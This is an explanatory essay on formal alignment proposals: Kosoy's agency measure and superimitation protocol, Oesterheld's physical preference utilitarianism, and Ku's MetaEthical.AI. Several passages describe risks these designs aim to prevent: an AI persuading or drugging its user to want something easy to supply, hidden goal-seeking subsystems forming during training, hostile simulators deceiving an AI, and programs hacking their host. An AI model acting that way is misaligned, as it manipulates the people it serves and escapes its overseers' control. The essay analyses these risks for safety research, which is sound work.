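The table applies this to the woman, again with invented numbers of bits:

| Goal attributed to her | Shortest program that does as well | Goal and prior | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cheap ticket that arrives by noon | 400 | 150 | 250 |
| To do exactly what she does | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| None, since all outcomes are equally good | 10 | 10 | 0 |
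| To pay a lot or miss the noon deadline | 10 | 155 | −145 |

If these were the only candidates, her score would be 250 bits. The last goal scores badly because even a program that does nothing would do better at it than she does.

The contrived goal can't score much above zero, whatever the numbers are. The shortest program that does at least as well as her policy can't be longer than $K(\pi)$, because her own policy qualifies. A description of $U_\pi$ has to include $\pi$, so it takes at least about $K(\pi)$ bits. The same reasoning excludes the contrived prior in which every departure from her habits leads to disaster. It also excludes a stone, because the program "lie still" is only a few bits long and no goal can give the stone a score higher than that length.

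MacDermott's prediction-based measure has no such penalty, but researchers can calculate it. No algorithm can calculate description complexity in general, so ADAM is a definition rather than a procedure. In the discussion of *PreDCA*, the suggested remedy is for the AI to make increasingly well-informed guesses using something like logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

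### What is known about the measure

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists four properties that Kosoy describes as easy to check:

- AIXI's score is infinite.
- A computable policy's score is at most about $K(\pi)$. Kosoy interprets the score as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency.
- There are computable policies with scores as high as one likes, and in these almost the whole description contributes.
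- Switching to another universal computer changes the score by at most a constant.

The last property is a clear improvement on the Legg-Hutter measure, because these scores have no upper limit. It helps less with low scores. If switching computers can change a score by 300 bits, a score of a million is still meaningful, but the woman's score of 250 might not be.

A commenter on the agenda raised a more serious problem: explicit planners can be very short. Suppose a planner searches by brute force for plans that suit whatever goal and prior we give it. Its description consists of the goal and prior, the search procedure, and a limit on how long to search. The goal and prior cancel out when we subtract $K(U,M)$. If the planner does at least as well as the woman, the difference for that goal can't exceed the number of bits needed to describe the search procedure and time limit. The 400-bit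 program in the table might be such a planner, with 150 bits for the goal and prior and 250 for the search. Even an enormous time limit can have a short description, because a few symbols can define a function that grows extremely fast. Some extremely capable programs might therefore have low scores. Short planners also limited Orseau and colleagues' test.

Kosoy accepts this and expects the present version to be only a toy model. A realistic one would also count computation. In an earlier version of the measure, she adds up the length of the program and the time and memory needed to prepare and run it. The formula uses the logarithm of the times, so a search through $2^n$ possibilities adds about as much to the total as $n$ bits of program length. If the 400-bit planner has to search through $2^{300}$ plans, its total rises to about 700 bits. The woman's score could then rise to as much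 as 550, provided that no program with a lower total matches her.

Other questions about ADAM are open:

- Kosoy defines two variants that replace the shortest program with the probability that a random policy does as well, as in the 2021 score. She doesn't know whether all three versions agree up to a constant.
- She conjectures that randomness rarely produces agency. A short program that tosses coins can easily produce a policy with a very long description, but on average the policy's score should not be much higher than the length of the program that produced it.
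- A machine with $n$ internal states can score at most on the order of $n\log n$. Nobody knows whether any machines come close to this.
- It is also unknown whether the possible scores are spread fairly evenly or have large gaps between them.

### When two goals produce the same policy

To infer what an agent wants, Kosoy would choose the utility functions that achieve the highest difference or come close to it. This is useful only if those functions roughly agree. She doesn't expect them to agree for a rock, which has no natural utility function, but hopes they do for policies with high scores.

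She tried to state this precisely for perfect agents whose prior is known. She conjectured that if a policy is AIXI for two computable utility functions, $U_1$ and $U_2$, then the two functions are locally equivalent. This means that among all histories with the same sufficiently long beginning, one function is the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Changing a utility function in this way doesn't affect an agent's choices, but squaring it can. For example, an agent would rather have a utility of 0.6 for certain than an even chance of 1 or 0. After squaring, the certain option is worth only 0.36 and the gamble is still worth 0.5, so the agent would choose the gamble.

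The conjecture is false as stated. Suppose that one morning both a train and a bus would get the woman to her sister, and she takes the train because it is slightly more comfortable. We can change her utility function so that every history in which she boards the bus that morning is worth 0, the worst possible value. Taking the train is still optimal, but the new function is not locally equivalent to the old one. Kosoy thinks a modified conjecture might be true.

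This counterexample matters in practice. An AI that could book her tickets might be able to offer her the bus along with something she could never have arranged herself. It would then need to know how much worse the bus was. Her policy determines this only if it includes a choice where she weighs the bus against other things, so the conjecture would need a condition guaranteeing such choices.

An AI that doesn't know the agent's prior also can't tell whether the woman avoids a connection because she thinks a delay is likely and would mind it a little, or because she thinks it unlikely and would mind it a lot. A delay with a probability of 0.4 and a utility of −1 affects her choice exactly as much as one with a probability of 0.1 and a utility of −4. Kosoy therefore suggests trying to recover only the product of probability and utility.

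### How far this answers Armstrong and Mindermann

ADAM gives none of the absurd pairs a high score. The woman who wants nothing and the woman whose every action is its own reward both score about zero, and the woman who wants the opposite of what she gets scores below zero. But this doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because they rank explanations by total length, including the planner, and ADAM leaves the planner out. It requires a description of the woman's goal and prior, but not of the ways she falls short, so her biases don't add to the description's length.

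Kosoy's measure can do this because it assumes that agents are good at getting what they want. Behaviour can't establish this, since a woman who reliably gets cheap tickets might be reliably failing to get expensive ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative. Kosoy's measure looks more like an example of what they asked for than the opposite of their view, which is how she presents it when she holds that behaviour is enough to infer a utility function. The assumption is short and general, nearly everyone already makes it about other people, and it doesn't require a catalogue of human biases.

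The assumption is weakest where people make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose the woman always buys her ticket at the last minute and pays more for it. A shorter program, say 380 bits, can then match her at getting cheap tickets. Subtracting 150 bits for the goal and prior leaves 230. A goal that also rewards buying late takes 160 bits with the prior. She is better at this goal, so a program that matches her might need 410 bits, which leaves 250. Because this difference is larger, the AI would conclude that she likes buying late, and it would buy late for her too.

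Kosoy's best reply is that people recognise their irrational behaviour as irrational, and usually change it once they learn about it. The woman's policy includes what she would do if somebody showed her how much she was wasting. If she would then start to buy early, a goal that rewards buying late fits that part of her policy badly, and its score falls. This is an advantage of working from a whole program instead of a record of past behaviour. But it depends on which arguments we count as informing her and which as merely persuading her. In an experiment on a famous puzzle about gambles, Slovic and Tversky argued for the answer they considered rational, and some participants changed their minds. Kosoy could take this as evidence that the participants had a settled preference all along, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite it as evidence that people's judgements about rationality are unstable.

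A simplicity penalty can also favour a crude version of what somebody wants. A reader of *PreDCA* compares a utility function that values happiness as a chemical state in the brain with one that values happiness as people would understand it if they were much wiser. Ordinary human behaviour serves both about equally well, but the chemical version is probably shorter. If it is shorter by 100 bits, the AI would consider it about $10^{30}$ times more likely, and might decide to keep everyone's brain in a vat. Penalising computation as well as length doesn't obviously help, because the chemical version may also be easier to compute.

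Kosoy also points out that an AI can presumably infer an agent's utility function exactly only as the agent's score approaches infinity, and in that limit the agent already acts optimally and needs no help. If the score is finite, the inferred goal will be slightly wrong, and the harm from pursuing the wrong goal might cancel the benefit of pursuing it more effectively. She therefore wants to give the AI an advantage that doesn't depend on a more exact inference, such as hardware faster than the brain of the person it is helping. The AI could then find better plans for the inferred goal, though it would also pursue any error in that goal more effectively.

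## Reading preferences off a low-level model of the world

Kosoy's scores apply to a program that the AI has already found. Two other proposals start from a physical description of the world and define what is good as a function of it. Oesterheld's *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2015) treats every region of the world as something that might have preferences, and adds up those preferences. June Ku's MetaEthical.AI starts from detailed models of particular human brains and works out what those people would value on reflection.

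### A world made of cells

Preference utilitarianism is the moral view that the best outcome is the one that most satisfies everyone's preferences in total. The economist John Harsanyi gave it a mathematical form, but he took the list of agents and their utility functions as given. Oesterheld objects that the physical world contains no such list. Brains obey the same physical laws as everything around them, so a complete theory has to define which objects have preferences and what those preferences are.

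Oesterheld works with a generalised cellular automaton, which consists of a set of cells $C$, a finite set of states $S$ that each cell can be in, and a function $d$ that turns the state of the whole world at one step into its state at the next. The Game of Life is an example in which each cell is on or off. In his version, the cells need not form a grid, and a cell's next state can depend on distant cells. He chose this setting because it is simple and contains nothing labelled "agent", and he does not claim that physics works this way.

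A "structure" is any finite set of cells together with their current states. The woman at the terminal is a structure, and so is her left hand. The cells need not be next to each other, so her right ear and a chair leg together are also a structure. A history $h$ is the whole series of world states. A utility function assigns a number to each history, so a structure can have preferences about things far away or long after it has stopped existing.

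### What somebody might have chosen a structure for

To learn what an unfamiliar organism wants, one could put it in various surroundings and see what it tends to increase. Some increases are poor evidence, however. Entropy rises almost everywhere, with or without the organism. Complicated goals are also less plausible from the start. Oesterheld accounts for both points with Bayes' rule. For a structure $s$ that exists at step $i$, the probability of a utility function $u$ is

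$$P(u\,|\,s@i)=\frac{P(s@i\,|\,u)\,P(u)}{\sum_{u'}P(s@i\,|\,u')\,P(u')}$$

The prior $P(u)$ favours simple utility functions, and Oesterheld suggests using the Solomonoff prior. $P(s@i\,|\,u)$ is the probability that an imaginary, approximately rational designer who wanted to maximise $u$ would have chosen $s$ for those cells at that step.

An invented example shows how the two factors interact. Take a region of 20 cells, each on or off, which allows about a million structures. Suppose the designer picks at random among the structures that achieve the goal. A designer who doesn't care about anything has a constant utility function and might pick any of the million. The table compares other goals with this indifference:

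| Structure | Goal | Structures that achieve it | Extra bits to describe the goal | Odds against indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Switch on a certain distant cell at step 50 | 64 | 10 | 16 to 1 |
| Irregular | An even number of cells on at step 50 | half of them | 10 | 1 to 512 |
| Irregular | Exactly this pattern, here and now | 1 | 30 | 1 to 1,024 |
| Blank | Exactly this pattern, here and now | 1 | 12 | 256 to 1 |

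The first goal does well because few structures achieve it and its description is short. The second resembles entropy, since half of all structures would achieve it anyway. The third is contrived, and its complexity outweighs its perfect fit.

The last row conflicts with Oesterheld's expectation that meaningless structures will almost certainly have constant utility functions. "All these cells are off" is a short description that fits only one structure in a million, so the blank region appears to have a preference for being blank, which is always satisfied. Kosoy's 2021 score has the same weakness if it draws random policies with equal probability, and the solution is similar too. If the indifferent designer favours simple structures, a blank region is no longer surprising. The formula allows this because Oesterheld leaves $P(s@i\,|\,u)$ open. He warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences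 might dominate the comparison between histories, and empty space could be one of them.

The imaginary-designer method also doesn't distinguish between what an object wants and what it is good for. Oesterheld equates the two deliberately, since a physical world contains only the structure and no hidden "true intention". By this definition, a hammer prefers driving nails, and a thermostat has its designer's goal. The causal test of Kenton and colleagues instead attributes that goal to the thermostat and its design process together. People are a harder case. Evolution gave women bodies well suited to having children, so the formula might assign a woman that goal even if she has decided against it.

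### Whether every region has preferences

The welfare of a structure is the average of its possible utility functions, weighted by their probabilities. Oesterheld calls this expected utility, but he doesn't think there is an actual utility function that the probabilities are about. They measure how far the structure has each goal. He then adds up the welfare of every structure at every step:

$$W(h)=\sum_i\;\sum_{s@i}\;\sum_u P(u\,|\,s@i)\;u(h)$$

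An approximately rational designer sometimes chooses badly, and the Solomonoff prior gives every computable utility function some weight, so every region has every computable goal to some degree. Under the simple mapping account, Putnam's rock runs every program outright, but on this approach a rock could have nearly all its goals only to a negligible degree.

Oesterheld prefers degrees because the usual dividing lines, such as being alive, having free will or being conscious, are very hard to define for an arrangement of cells. niplav (2023), a critic of preference utilitarianism, raises a similar problem for the view in general, asking where in the world preferences are and which physical structures have them. In *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, a Center on Long-Term Risk essay that Oesterheld cites, Brian Tomasik also asks how to weigh the entities that count, and describes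 a tension between weighing them by power and by number.

Oesterheld's sum weights them by number, which has odd results. Suppose 20 cells in the woman's body don't affect her goals. Leaving out any combination of these cells gives a slightly different structure with much the same preferences, so she enters the sum more than a million times at each step. Each further irrelevant cell doubles the count, so a large person could easily outweigh a small one. Preferences that are negligible individually may also add up to a significant total, because regions vastly outnumber people. A grid of only 100 cells contains about $10^{30}$ regions at every step.

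Oesterheld relies on constant utility functions to keep most of these regions out of the comparison. A structure with a constant utility function is indifferent between all histories. But different histories contain different structures, so the indifferent ones drop out of the total only if the constant is zero. If it were positive, a world would be better simply for containing more indifferent structures.

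Oesterheld also considers treating utility functions like diseases that a doctor infers from symptoms. A structure could have several utility functions or none, just as a patient can have several diseases or none. A rock would then have no utility function, rather than a constant one. He chose instead to make each structure's probabilities over utility functions add up to 1, which gives a region containing a puddle the same total weight as one containing a brain.

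### What Oesterheld leaves open

The world model and the sum are defined exactly, but the two distributions that determine every preference are not. Oesterheld calls the prior $P(u)$ ultimately subjective, and says that $P(s@i\,|\,u)$ depends on exactly what the hypothesis $u$ is supposed to express. His moral principle therefore varies with both choices. Working out what the designer would choose also requires a theory of rational decision. If a structure cooperates with its exact copy in a prisoner's dilemma, a designer who follows evidential decision theory might well choose it to score points, but one who follows causal decision theory would not. The structure's apparent goals therefore depend on which theory is right.

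A known problem with adding up different individuals' utilities is that doubling someone's utility function doubles their influence on the total without changing their preferences. Oesterheld sets this problem aside but notes that restricting utilities to the range from 0 to 1 would help with normalisation and avoid infinite values.

The total can be infinite, or depend on the order in which the terms are added. Oesterheld partly solves this by subtracting one history's series from another's term by term and checking whether the result is positive. This can make two histories comparable even if both have infinite totals. When this method gives no answer, he suggests calling the histories incomparable or about equally good.

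The Solomonoff prior is uncomputable, so the full formula is too, even for a simulated grid. With a finite world, a finite list of utility functions and some agreed way for the designer to choose, the formula would be computable, but the calculation would be enormous. Applying it to the real world would also require translating it into actual physics and having complete information about every particle. Oesterheld adds that because nobody can run the formula, it is hard to tell whether its results are absurd.

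### Matching a decision algorithm to a brain

*Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (Ku, 2019) avoids the search through all regions because the main function of its program takes the world and the set of brains as separate inputs. Somebody or something else must therefore have already decided which parts of the world are brains. Ku assumes unlimited computing power and a complete low-level causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it. He imagines an oracle that supplies the models, though detailed computer emulations of brains would probably be enough. Children and animals count only insofar as the adults care about them.

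The AI first has to describe each brain in terms of beliefs and preferences. Ku's *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019) sets out the conditions. A decision algorithm is a mathematical object with a fixed form, and an implementation function $f$ translates brain states into its states. The translation has to give the same result by two routes. One can let the brain change and then translate, or translate first and then let the algorithm run. If $B$ is the brain's transition and $D$ the algorithm's, then roughly

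$$f(B(b))=D(f(b))$$

for every brain state $b$. This covers states the brain never actually enters, so a mere record of the woman's day would not satisfy it. Ku takes the account of implementation from Chalmers and combines it with Dennett's intentional stance.

Many algorithms could meet this condition, and Ku chooses between them by four criteria:

- **Compression.** The algorithm should give a short description of how the brain's states change.
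- **Coherence.** Its credences should obey the laws of probability and fit the causal models that it represents.
- **Instrumental rationality.** It should choose well by its own utility functions, including those about what to value and how to decide.
- **Ambition.** It should explain as much of the brain as possible.

Coherence and instrumental rationality together amount to what philosophers call charity, which means interpreting people as mostly making sense. Charity supplies the kind of assumption about rationality that Armstrong and Mindermann showed an observer needs. But the criteria can conflict, and the result then depends on the weight given to each. If the woman always buys her ticket at the last minute, one algorithm might model her as preferring to buy late and satisfying that preference perfectly. Another might model her as wanting cheap tickets but tending to procrastinate.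 Rationality favours the first algorithm, while compression could favour either.

### What a thermostat wants

Ku's AI reads preferences from the brain, but most preferences are about things outside the brain. In the discussion of Ku's *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* (2021), a commenter gives the example of a thermostat whose metal spring opens or closes a switch. Nobody can tell what temperature it "wants" without knowing whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. The commenter argues that human desires likewise depend on the world the brain is connected to. An AI might conclude that humans value pleasant brain states if it first met people with their pleasure centres wired up, but nutritious food or healthy babies if it first met their distant ancestors.

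The objection also applies to Oesterheld, because his probabilities depend on the structure, its place and its time, but not on its surroundings. However, his sum includes larger structures that contain both the thermostat and the heater.

Ku replies that the simplest systems refer only to their own sensory states. A more complex brain refers to an outside object if interpreting it as referring to "the cause of these sensations" explains its workings better than interpreting it as referring to "these sensations". Suppose the woman would refuse a drug that made her hallucinate a visit to her sister. A wish to see the person who causes the sights and sounds of a visit explains the refusal, while a wish for the sights and sounds alone does not. This also gives the AI a reason to treat her as caring about more than the signals in her nerves.

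The commenter then asks for whom the explanation is better. An observer with perfect knowledge of physics could predict every movement of the woman's finger from her particles, without mentioning a sister or a ticket. The commenter would want to tell such an observer to model people by their own standards for beliefs and desires. Ku's compression criterion partly answers the question, since an algorithm's length depends on the choice of reference machine but not on what the observer already knows. But an observer that can predict perfectly has no reason to compress anything, so the developers have to impose compression as a standard, along with charity.

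### Idealising and combining preferences

Ku wants the AI to act on the utility function that a person's own decision algorithm would reach by making better decisions about what to value, without "unrelated distortions", rather than on the person's present preferences. The AI simulates every possible continuation of the person and combines the continuations' utility functions. A continuation has more weight if its conclusions better satisfy the person's own standards for choosing values, if it remains recognisably the same agent, and if it is more likely.

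This stage could correct the mistake about late purchases. In one continuation, the woman works out how much she is wasting, judges the habit bad by her own standards, and starts to buy early. In another, a head injury leaves her with a passion for expensive tickets. The second continuation has little weight because, unlike in the first, the change does not come from her standards.

A reader of the 2019 summary asked how to tell a distortion from a value, since one person's bias may be another's taste, and added that distortions are much of what makes people unique. Ku answers that a distortion is any change in values that isn't governed by satisfying the person's higher-order standards, whatever those turn out to be. Ku doesn't expect every agent to share the same ones, so the procedure need not make everyone alike. This answer is consistent, but it makes the outcome depend on the higher-order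 preferences the AI attributed in the first stage. Those are probably harder to establish than a taste for cheap tickets, since people act on them less often.

Another commenter asked about people whose social position makes them want to keep their moral views from changing through further reflection. Ku replied that such a wish counts only if people would endorse it by the standards they use when they reflect. But someone whose deepest standard is loyalty to a creed might endorse it.

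The same commenter compared the design with Paul Christiano's 2012 proposal of "indirect normativity", which relies less on a particular theory of ethics. Ku objects that Christiano's proposal simulates whole people, biases included, who might stagnate or slowly go insane in strange circumstances. Ku argues that extrapolating only a person's reasoning about values would be cleaner. But Ku had already tried to extract the standards from the brain and apply them directly, and gave this up because brains are too messy. Ku's final version also simulates whole brains, so its advantage depends on the weights that are supposed to discount the bad continuations.

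To compare different people's preferences, the AI translates each utility function from the person's own concepts into events in the world. The woman's "my sister" and the sister's "me" then refer to the same person. A social welfare function combines the translated functions into a compromise, which Ku likens to a centre of gravity.

A reader pointed out that this compromise only ranked outcomes. From a ranking of best, middle and worst, an AI could not tell whether the middle outcome is better than an even chance of the other two, and it would face such choices constantly. Ku agreed and proposed ranking lotteries instead of outcomes. The reader also noticed that if people come to regard two outcomes as the same, the relative distances between people's rankings change, which can change the compromise. Ku replied that the initial version takes the division of the world into outcomes as given,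 perhaps from the AI's own world model.

### What Ku's program specifies

Ku wrote the whole proposal as code in setlX, a programming language based on set theory, which makes it far more explicit than Oesterheld's formula. One reader still doubted that anyone knew how to carry out steps such as mapping each brain to "its rational self's values". Ku asked the reader to name a specific function that nobody could compute. Ku knew of only one, the calculation of description complexity, which could be replaced by a finite approximation. The rest should be computable in principle, though the time required might be "super-duper exponentially exponential".

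In 2019 Ku estimated that about 42% of the procedures had automated tests, mostly the easier ones, because current computers can't run code written for an infinitely powerful one. These tests can catch programming errors, but they can't show whether the four criteria would attribute sensible preferences to a real brain. Even a completely explicit program can attribute the wrong preferences.

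## Computational superimitation, a protocol built on an agent detector

Kosoy's protocol has to find the people itself, whereas Ku's program is given their brains as an input. It uses the bridge transform to work out which programs a universe runs, then her agency scores to work out which of those programs are agents and what their goals are. She calls the combination an agent detector, a function that takes any hypothesis about the universe and returns the agents in it. Because the detector returns each agent as a program, it should also determine what the woman at the terminal would do in situations that never arose, and where her boundary lies. Kosoy doesn't yet know what that boundary would look like for a human.

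She published the first version in 2022 as PreDCA, short for "precursor detection, classification and assistance". She revised it as physicalist superimitation in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* in 2023, and has since renamed it computational superimitation. In superimitation, an AI receives somebody's policy and pursues the same goals much more effectively, whereas inverse reinforcement learning usually aims only to match the demonstrator or to do the same thing with fewer mistakes.

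The 2022 version looked for every human who could have prevented the AI from existing, and combined their goals. It needed a classifier to recognise humans and detect hostile agents. The 2023 version looks for a single user, identified by how closely she interacts with the AI. It relies on an unproved conjecture instead of the classifier. Kosoy leaves the extension to groups of users as an exercise for the reader.

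### From hypotheses to a policy

The 2023 specification has five steps. The AI carries out the first four for each hypothesis:

1. Find the programs that the universe runs if the hypothesis is true.
2. Keep the programs that score highly enough as agents.
3. Pick out the user. If there is no user, or more than one, discard the hypothesis.
4. Infer the user's utility function.
5. Choose the policy with the highest expected utility over the remaining hypotheses, using each hypothesis's own user.

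Suppose the AI can book a slow, cheap train or a fast, expensive one, and is unsure who is at the terminal. With invented numbers:

| Hypothesis | Credence | Utility of the slow train | Utility of the fast train |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman is at the terminal | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Her brother is at the terminal | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| The camera is showing a recording | 0.1 | no user | no user |

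The slow train scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.60 and the fast train scores 0.57, so the AI books the slow one. But as with Oesterheld's sum, the choice depends on how each person's utilities are scaled. Doubling the brother's utilities would make the fast train win by 0.84 to 0.72. In 2022 Kosoy left open how to put different users on one scale, and suggested a vote as an alternative. Votes would be weighted by each hypothesis's credence, so the woman's hypothesis would beat her brother's by 0.6 to 0.3 however their utilities were scaled.

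*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also describes an optional bargaining step. The AI infers each possible user's beliefs as well as their goals, and treats the policy it has just chosen as the fallback. It then applies Nash bargaining, which picks the policy with the largest product of the users' gains over the fallback. Kosoy wants this step because it would allow acausal trade, in which parties who can't communicate each make concessions, expecting the other to do the same.

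No computer could go through every hypothesis in this way, but Kosoy hopes that a feasible algorithm will approximate the result.

A critic of the 2022 version found a problem with the first step. Suppose one program searches for a proof that a formal system is consistent. Another simulates a person in a room with a computer that gives them an electric shock if it finds a contradiction in the same system, and outputs whether the person screamed. An AI with some knowledge of logic can infer that exactly one of the two searches can succeed. If the universe runs only the first program, the physical facts still determine whether the simulated person would have screamed, so the bridge transform seems to imply that the simulation is running too.

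Kosoy answered that a person in a room produces many more outputs than one scream, including everything they do before and after it. The plain search gives no information about those other outputs, so the detector would not find a person there. Her answer works because a person's program has so many outputs, but for a program with a single bit of output, the transform can't distinguish a run of the program from information about its result.

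### Agents that could have prevented the AI

In PreDCA, the AI starts by looking for its "precursors". Let $G$ be the AI's program and $H$ another agent that exists if the hypothesis is true. $H$ is a precursor of $G$ if $H$ could have followed some policy under which $G$ would never have run. The precursors include the engineer who switched the AI on, her cat, which could have chewed through the power cable, and any distant aliens who could have invaded in time. Systems that the AI builds later are not precursors, because their existence depends on what the AI does.

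To test whether the engineer is a precursor, the AI has to suppose that she followed a different policy. The infra-Bayesian rule for counterfactuals works for the AI's own future actions because the AI's hypotheses leave those open. But a hypothesis may specify that the engineer switched the AI on. Supposing that she didn't would contradict that hypothesis, so the test would give no answer, and the definition could miss her even though she is the most obvious precursor.

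To fix this, Kosoy proposes also testing vaguer versions of the hypothesis, provided they don't take much longer to describe. One version might specify only that the engineer was standing next to the switch. She hopes that at least one of these versions will leave open whether the AI is created, but she has not proved that such a version has a short enough description.

Kosoy later proposed a definition of influence that doesn't require anyone to follow a different policy. It applies the bridge transform twice. The first application establishes which facts about a chosen set of programs are physically manifest. The second treats those facts as if they were the physical world and works out which programs' outputs they depend on. If the set contains only the AI's program, this gives the programs that affect whether and how the AI runs. Kosoy wasn't sure which of two natural ways to set up the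 second application is right.

After finding its precursors, the AI still has to tell the engineer, the cat and the aliens apart. PreDCA therefore needed a classifier to label humans "benign" and label animals and earlier AIs "irrelevant". The classifier would also have to find at least one "malign" agent in most of the hypotheses in which a hostile intelligence is simulating the AI, so that the AI could discard those hypotheses. Kosoy suggested combining the agency score, the computing power each agent seems to have, and a rough model of humans from neuroscience. She admitted she had no concrete plan for building the classifier, because it would require knowledge from outside computer science. The critic thought a rough model would not be enough, since a hostile agent could resemble a human as closely as the AI's hypotheses allowed.

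### The loop between the screen and the camera

Identifying the user by her closeness to the AI takes much of the work away from the classifier. Kosoy measures this closeness with mutual information. The AI considers what would happen if it acted at random at some moment, and works out how much another agent's observations would reveal about its action:

$$I(A;O)=H(A)-H(A\,|\,O)$$

Here $H(A)$ is the uncertainty about the action in bits, and $H(A\,|\,O)$ is the uncertainty left for someone who knows the agent's observations. Suppose the AI prints one of eight symbols at random, so $H(A)$ is 3 bits. The woman reads the symbol, so her observations carry all 3 bits. A man in the corridor hears only whether the terminal beeps, which it does for half the symbols, so his observations carry 1 bit.

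The agent must also affect the AI in return, and Kosoy uses the time this takes to identify it. If the AI prints a symbol at 9:00, the woman's reaction might reach the camera within two seconds. Her sister might hear about it by telephone, and the sister's reply might reach the AI ten minutes later. Within the first five seconds, only the woman has both been affected by the AI and affected it in return. The camera can't record every signal in her nerves, so we can't expect the AI to receive as much information as it sends out. Kosoy therefore suggested setting a short time limit and choosing the agent with the most mutual information within it.

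In later versions, every agent whose loop with the AI is tight enough counts as a user, and the AI discards any hypothesis with more than one. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* therefore warns that the developers must set the agency threshold correctly and make sure that nobody else is in the room. It compares the danger to *The Fly*, a film in which a scientist tests a teleporter without noticing the insect inside. If a fly scored as an agent, the AI would find two users, discard the true hypothesis, and plan only for false ones. A phone running a capable AI model would be more likely than a fly to count as a second user, and might react to the screen faster than the woman does.

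### Why the AI reads only the user's past

An AI that served whatever its user wanted at each moment would have a reason to change what she wants. It could persuade or drug her into wanting something easy to supply. Kosoy removes this incentive by defining the user as she was before the AI had any effect on her, so changing her afterwards doesn't change the utility function that the AI maximises. The causal analysis that identifies the user also identifies when the AI's influence on her begins.

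The AI still gets her whole policy, because it looks for her program and not just a record of her past behaviour. Several programs may fit what the AI knows about her, and Kosoy expects to choose between them by description complexity.

An AI that learns about a person only through what she does might miss her reasons. Kosoy's framework can include some of her thinking, because it models an agent as having an internal computer and counts the agent's use of that computer among its actions and observations. If she multiplies 678 by 987 in her head before she answers, the multiplication is part of her policy. To attribute the multiplication to her, the AI must also find that the universe runs it.

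The critic worried that fixing the goals at one moment would permanently shape the future, because the AI might preserve the quirks of a particular person or civilisation along with their considered values. Kosoy replied that she doesn't think such "lock-in" is a meaningful concern. As the critic understood her, she wants an AI to serve her present preferences, which can include a wish for humanity to flourish and change. Her reply is reasonable if the inference is perfect. But a wish to leave room for moral change affects few of the woman's everyday choices, so an inference that penalises complexity is especially likely to miss it.

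### Simulations and the agreement conjecture

Kosoy counts an AI as aligned if it maximises the user's expected utility as judged by the user's own beliefs. The AI can still come to know more than the user, as people want it to, because in her account it should start with beliefs like the user's and then gather more evidence. A person choosing which AI to run would rationally pick one that met this standard. The right utility function isn't enough to meet it, because an AI with strange enough starting beliefs could do terrible things on the user's behalf.

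The main danger is the one Kappa faced, when a distant intelligence simulated Kappa's surroundings to make Kappa believe it was inside the simulation. After PreDCA's classifier proved so hard to specify, Kosoy looked for a reason why the AI would not need one. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* states this reason as the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture, which is that two physicalist agents in the same universe, with similar priors and mostly the same evidence, will end up with similar beliefs. The theory has no proper rule for updating beliefs, so "similar beliefs" has to mean that the agents act as if their beliefs were similar.

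Suppose some simulators want to influence Alice, who is far more powerful than Bob. If both are Cartesian agents, Alice will think it much more likely that she is in a simulation than Bob will think he is, because few simulators would have a reason to imitate his point of view. Suppose instead that both are physicalists and Alice can see Bob clearly. Nobody can deceive Alice without simulating Bob as well. Bob regards any running copy of his program as himself, so he expects to be in that simulation too, and he and Alice give it similar credence.

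With the AI as Alice and the woman as Bob, the AI might still come to believe it was in a simulation. But the woman ought to believe the same, given the same evidence, and she would still be the agent in front of the camera, so the AI would go on working for her.

The critic suggested that a simulator might arrange a tighter loop with the AI than the woman has, for instance by changing the simulated world slightly in response to everything the AI did. Kosoy answered that a simulation has to reproduce whatever the AI can see, including its exchanges with the woman, or the AI's observations would refute the simulation hypothesis. The simulator therefore can't remove her from the loop. It might delay her signals slightly in places the AI has not measured, such as parts of her brain, but a small delay would leave her inside the threshold. If the simulator got inside the threshold as well, there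 would be two users, and the AI would discard the hypothesis.

Kosoy is more concerned about a simulation containing only a rough sketch of the woman, good enough to fool the AI but too crude to register as an agent. The detector might then find only one user, the simulator. She suggests extending the detector to accept crude simulations. Alternatively, anything good enough to imitate the woman's side of a long conversation may have to be an agent with much the same goals, in which case the problem would not arise. She expects that deciding between these possibilities will take more mathematics.

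In 2022 Kosoy also wasn't sure whether the conjecture requires the two agents to have similar utility functions. If it does, the argument may be circular, because the AI acquires the woman's utility function only by identifying her correctly, which is what the conjecture is supposed to guarantee. She hoped that the circularity might work out favourably, as it does when Löb's theorem lets two FairBots cooperate.

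It is also unclear whether the woman is a physicalist agent. If she isn't, Kosoy sees two alternatives. The AI could give the woman's point of view the privileged position that AIXI gives to its own, or it could remain a physicalist and translate her utility function into one about computations. The first was only a very early sketch in 2023. The monotonicity principle was an obstacle to the second, but Ogren's revision has since removed that principle. Finally, the AI's prior would probably differ from the woman's, much as two versions of the Solomonoff prior differ when they use different universal computers. This difference matters little if the AI can learn from its mistakes, but some mistakes are irreversible.

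### Goal-seeking inside the learning procedure

Kosoy knows of no other protocol with an explanation of why the AI wouldn't acquire hidden goals during training. Her explanation assumes an AI that learns hypotheses about the world and then calculates the best policy from them. She suspects that the calculation can't produce a goal-seeking subsystem, since it involves no learning. Any such subsystem would have to be part of a hypothesis, and a plausible hypothesis that steers the AI towards somebody else's goals would look like a hostile simulation. The agreement conjecture would address such hypotheses.

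The critic pointed out that a real AI couldn't check every hypothesis by brute force. It would use complicated shortcuts to decide which hypotheses to consider, and a goal-seeking subsystem could form within those shortcuts. That subsystem might favour hypotheses that described the woman slightly wrongly in ways that served its goals.

Kosoy replied that the AI would not rely on such shortcuts. It would use an algorithm that provably, or at least by well-supported conjecture, converges to the correct hypothesis with high probability. Mathematicians have results like this for some simple learning algorithms. She addressed separately the danger that a program might hack the computer it runs on. She would give the AI a prior under which most programs are harmless but some aren't, so that it would neither run programs recklessly nor refuse to run any.

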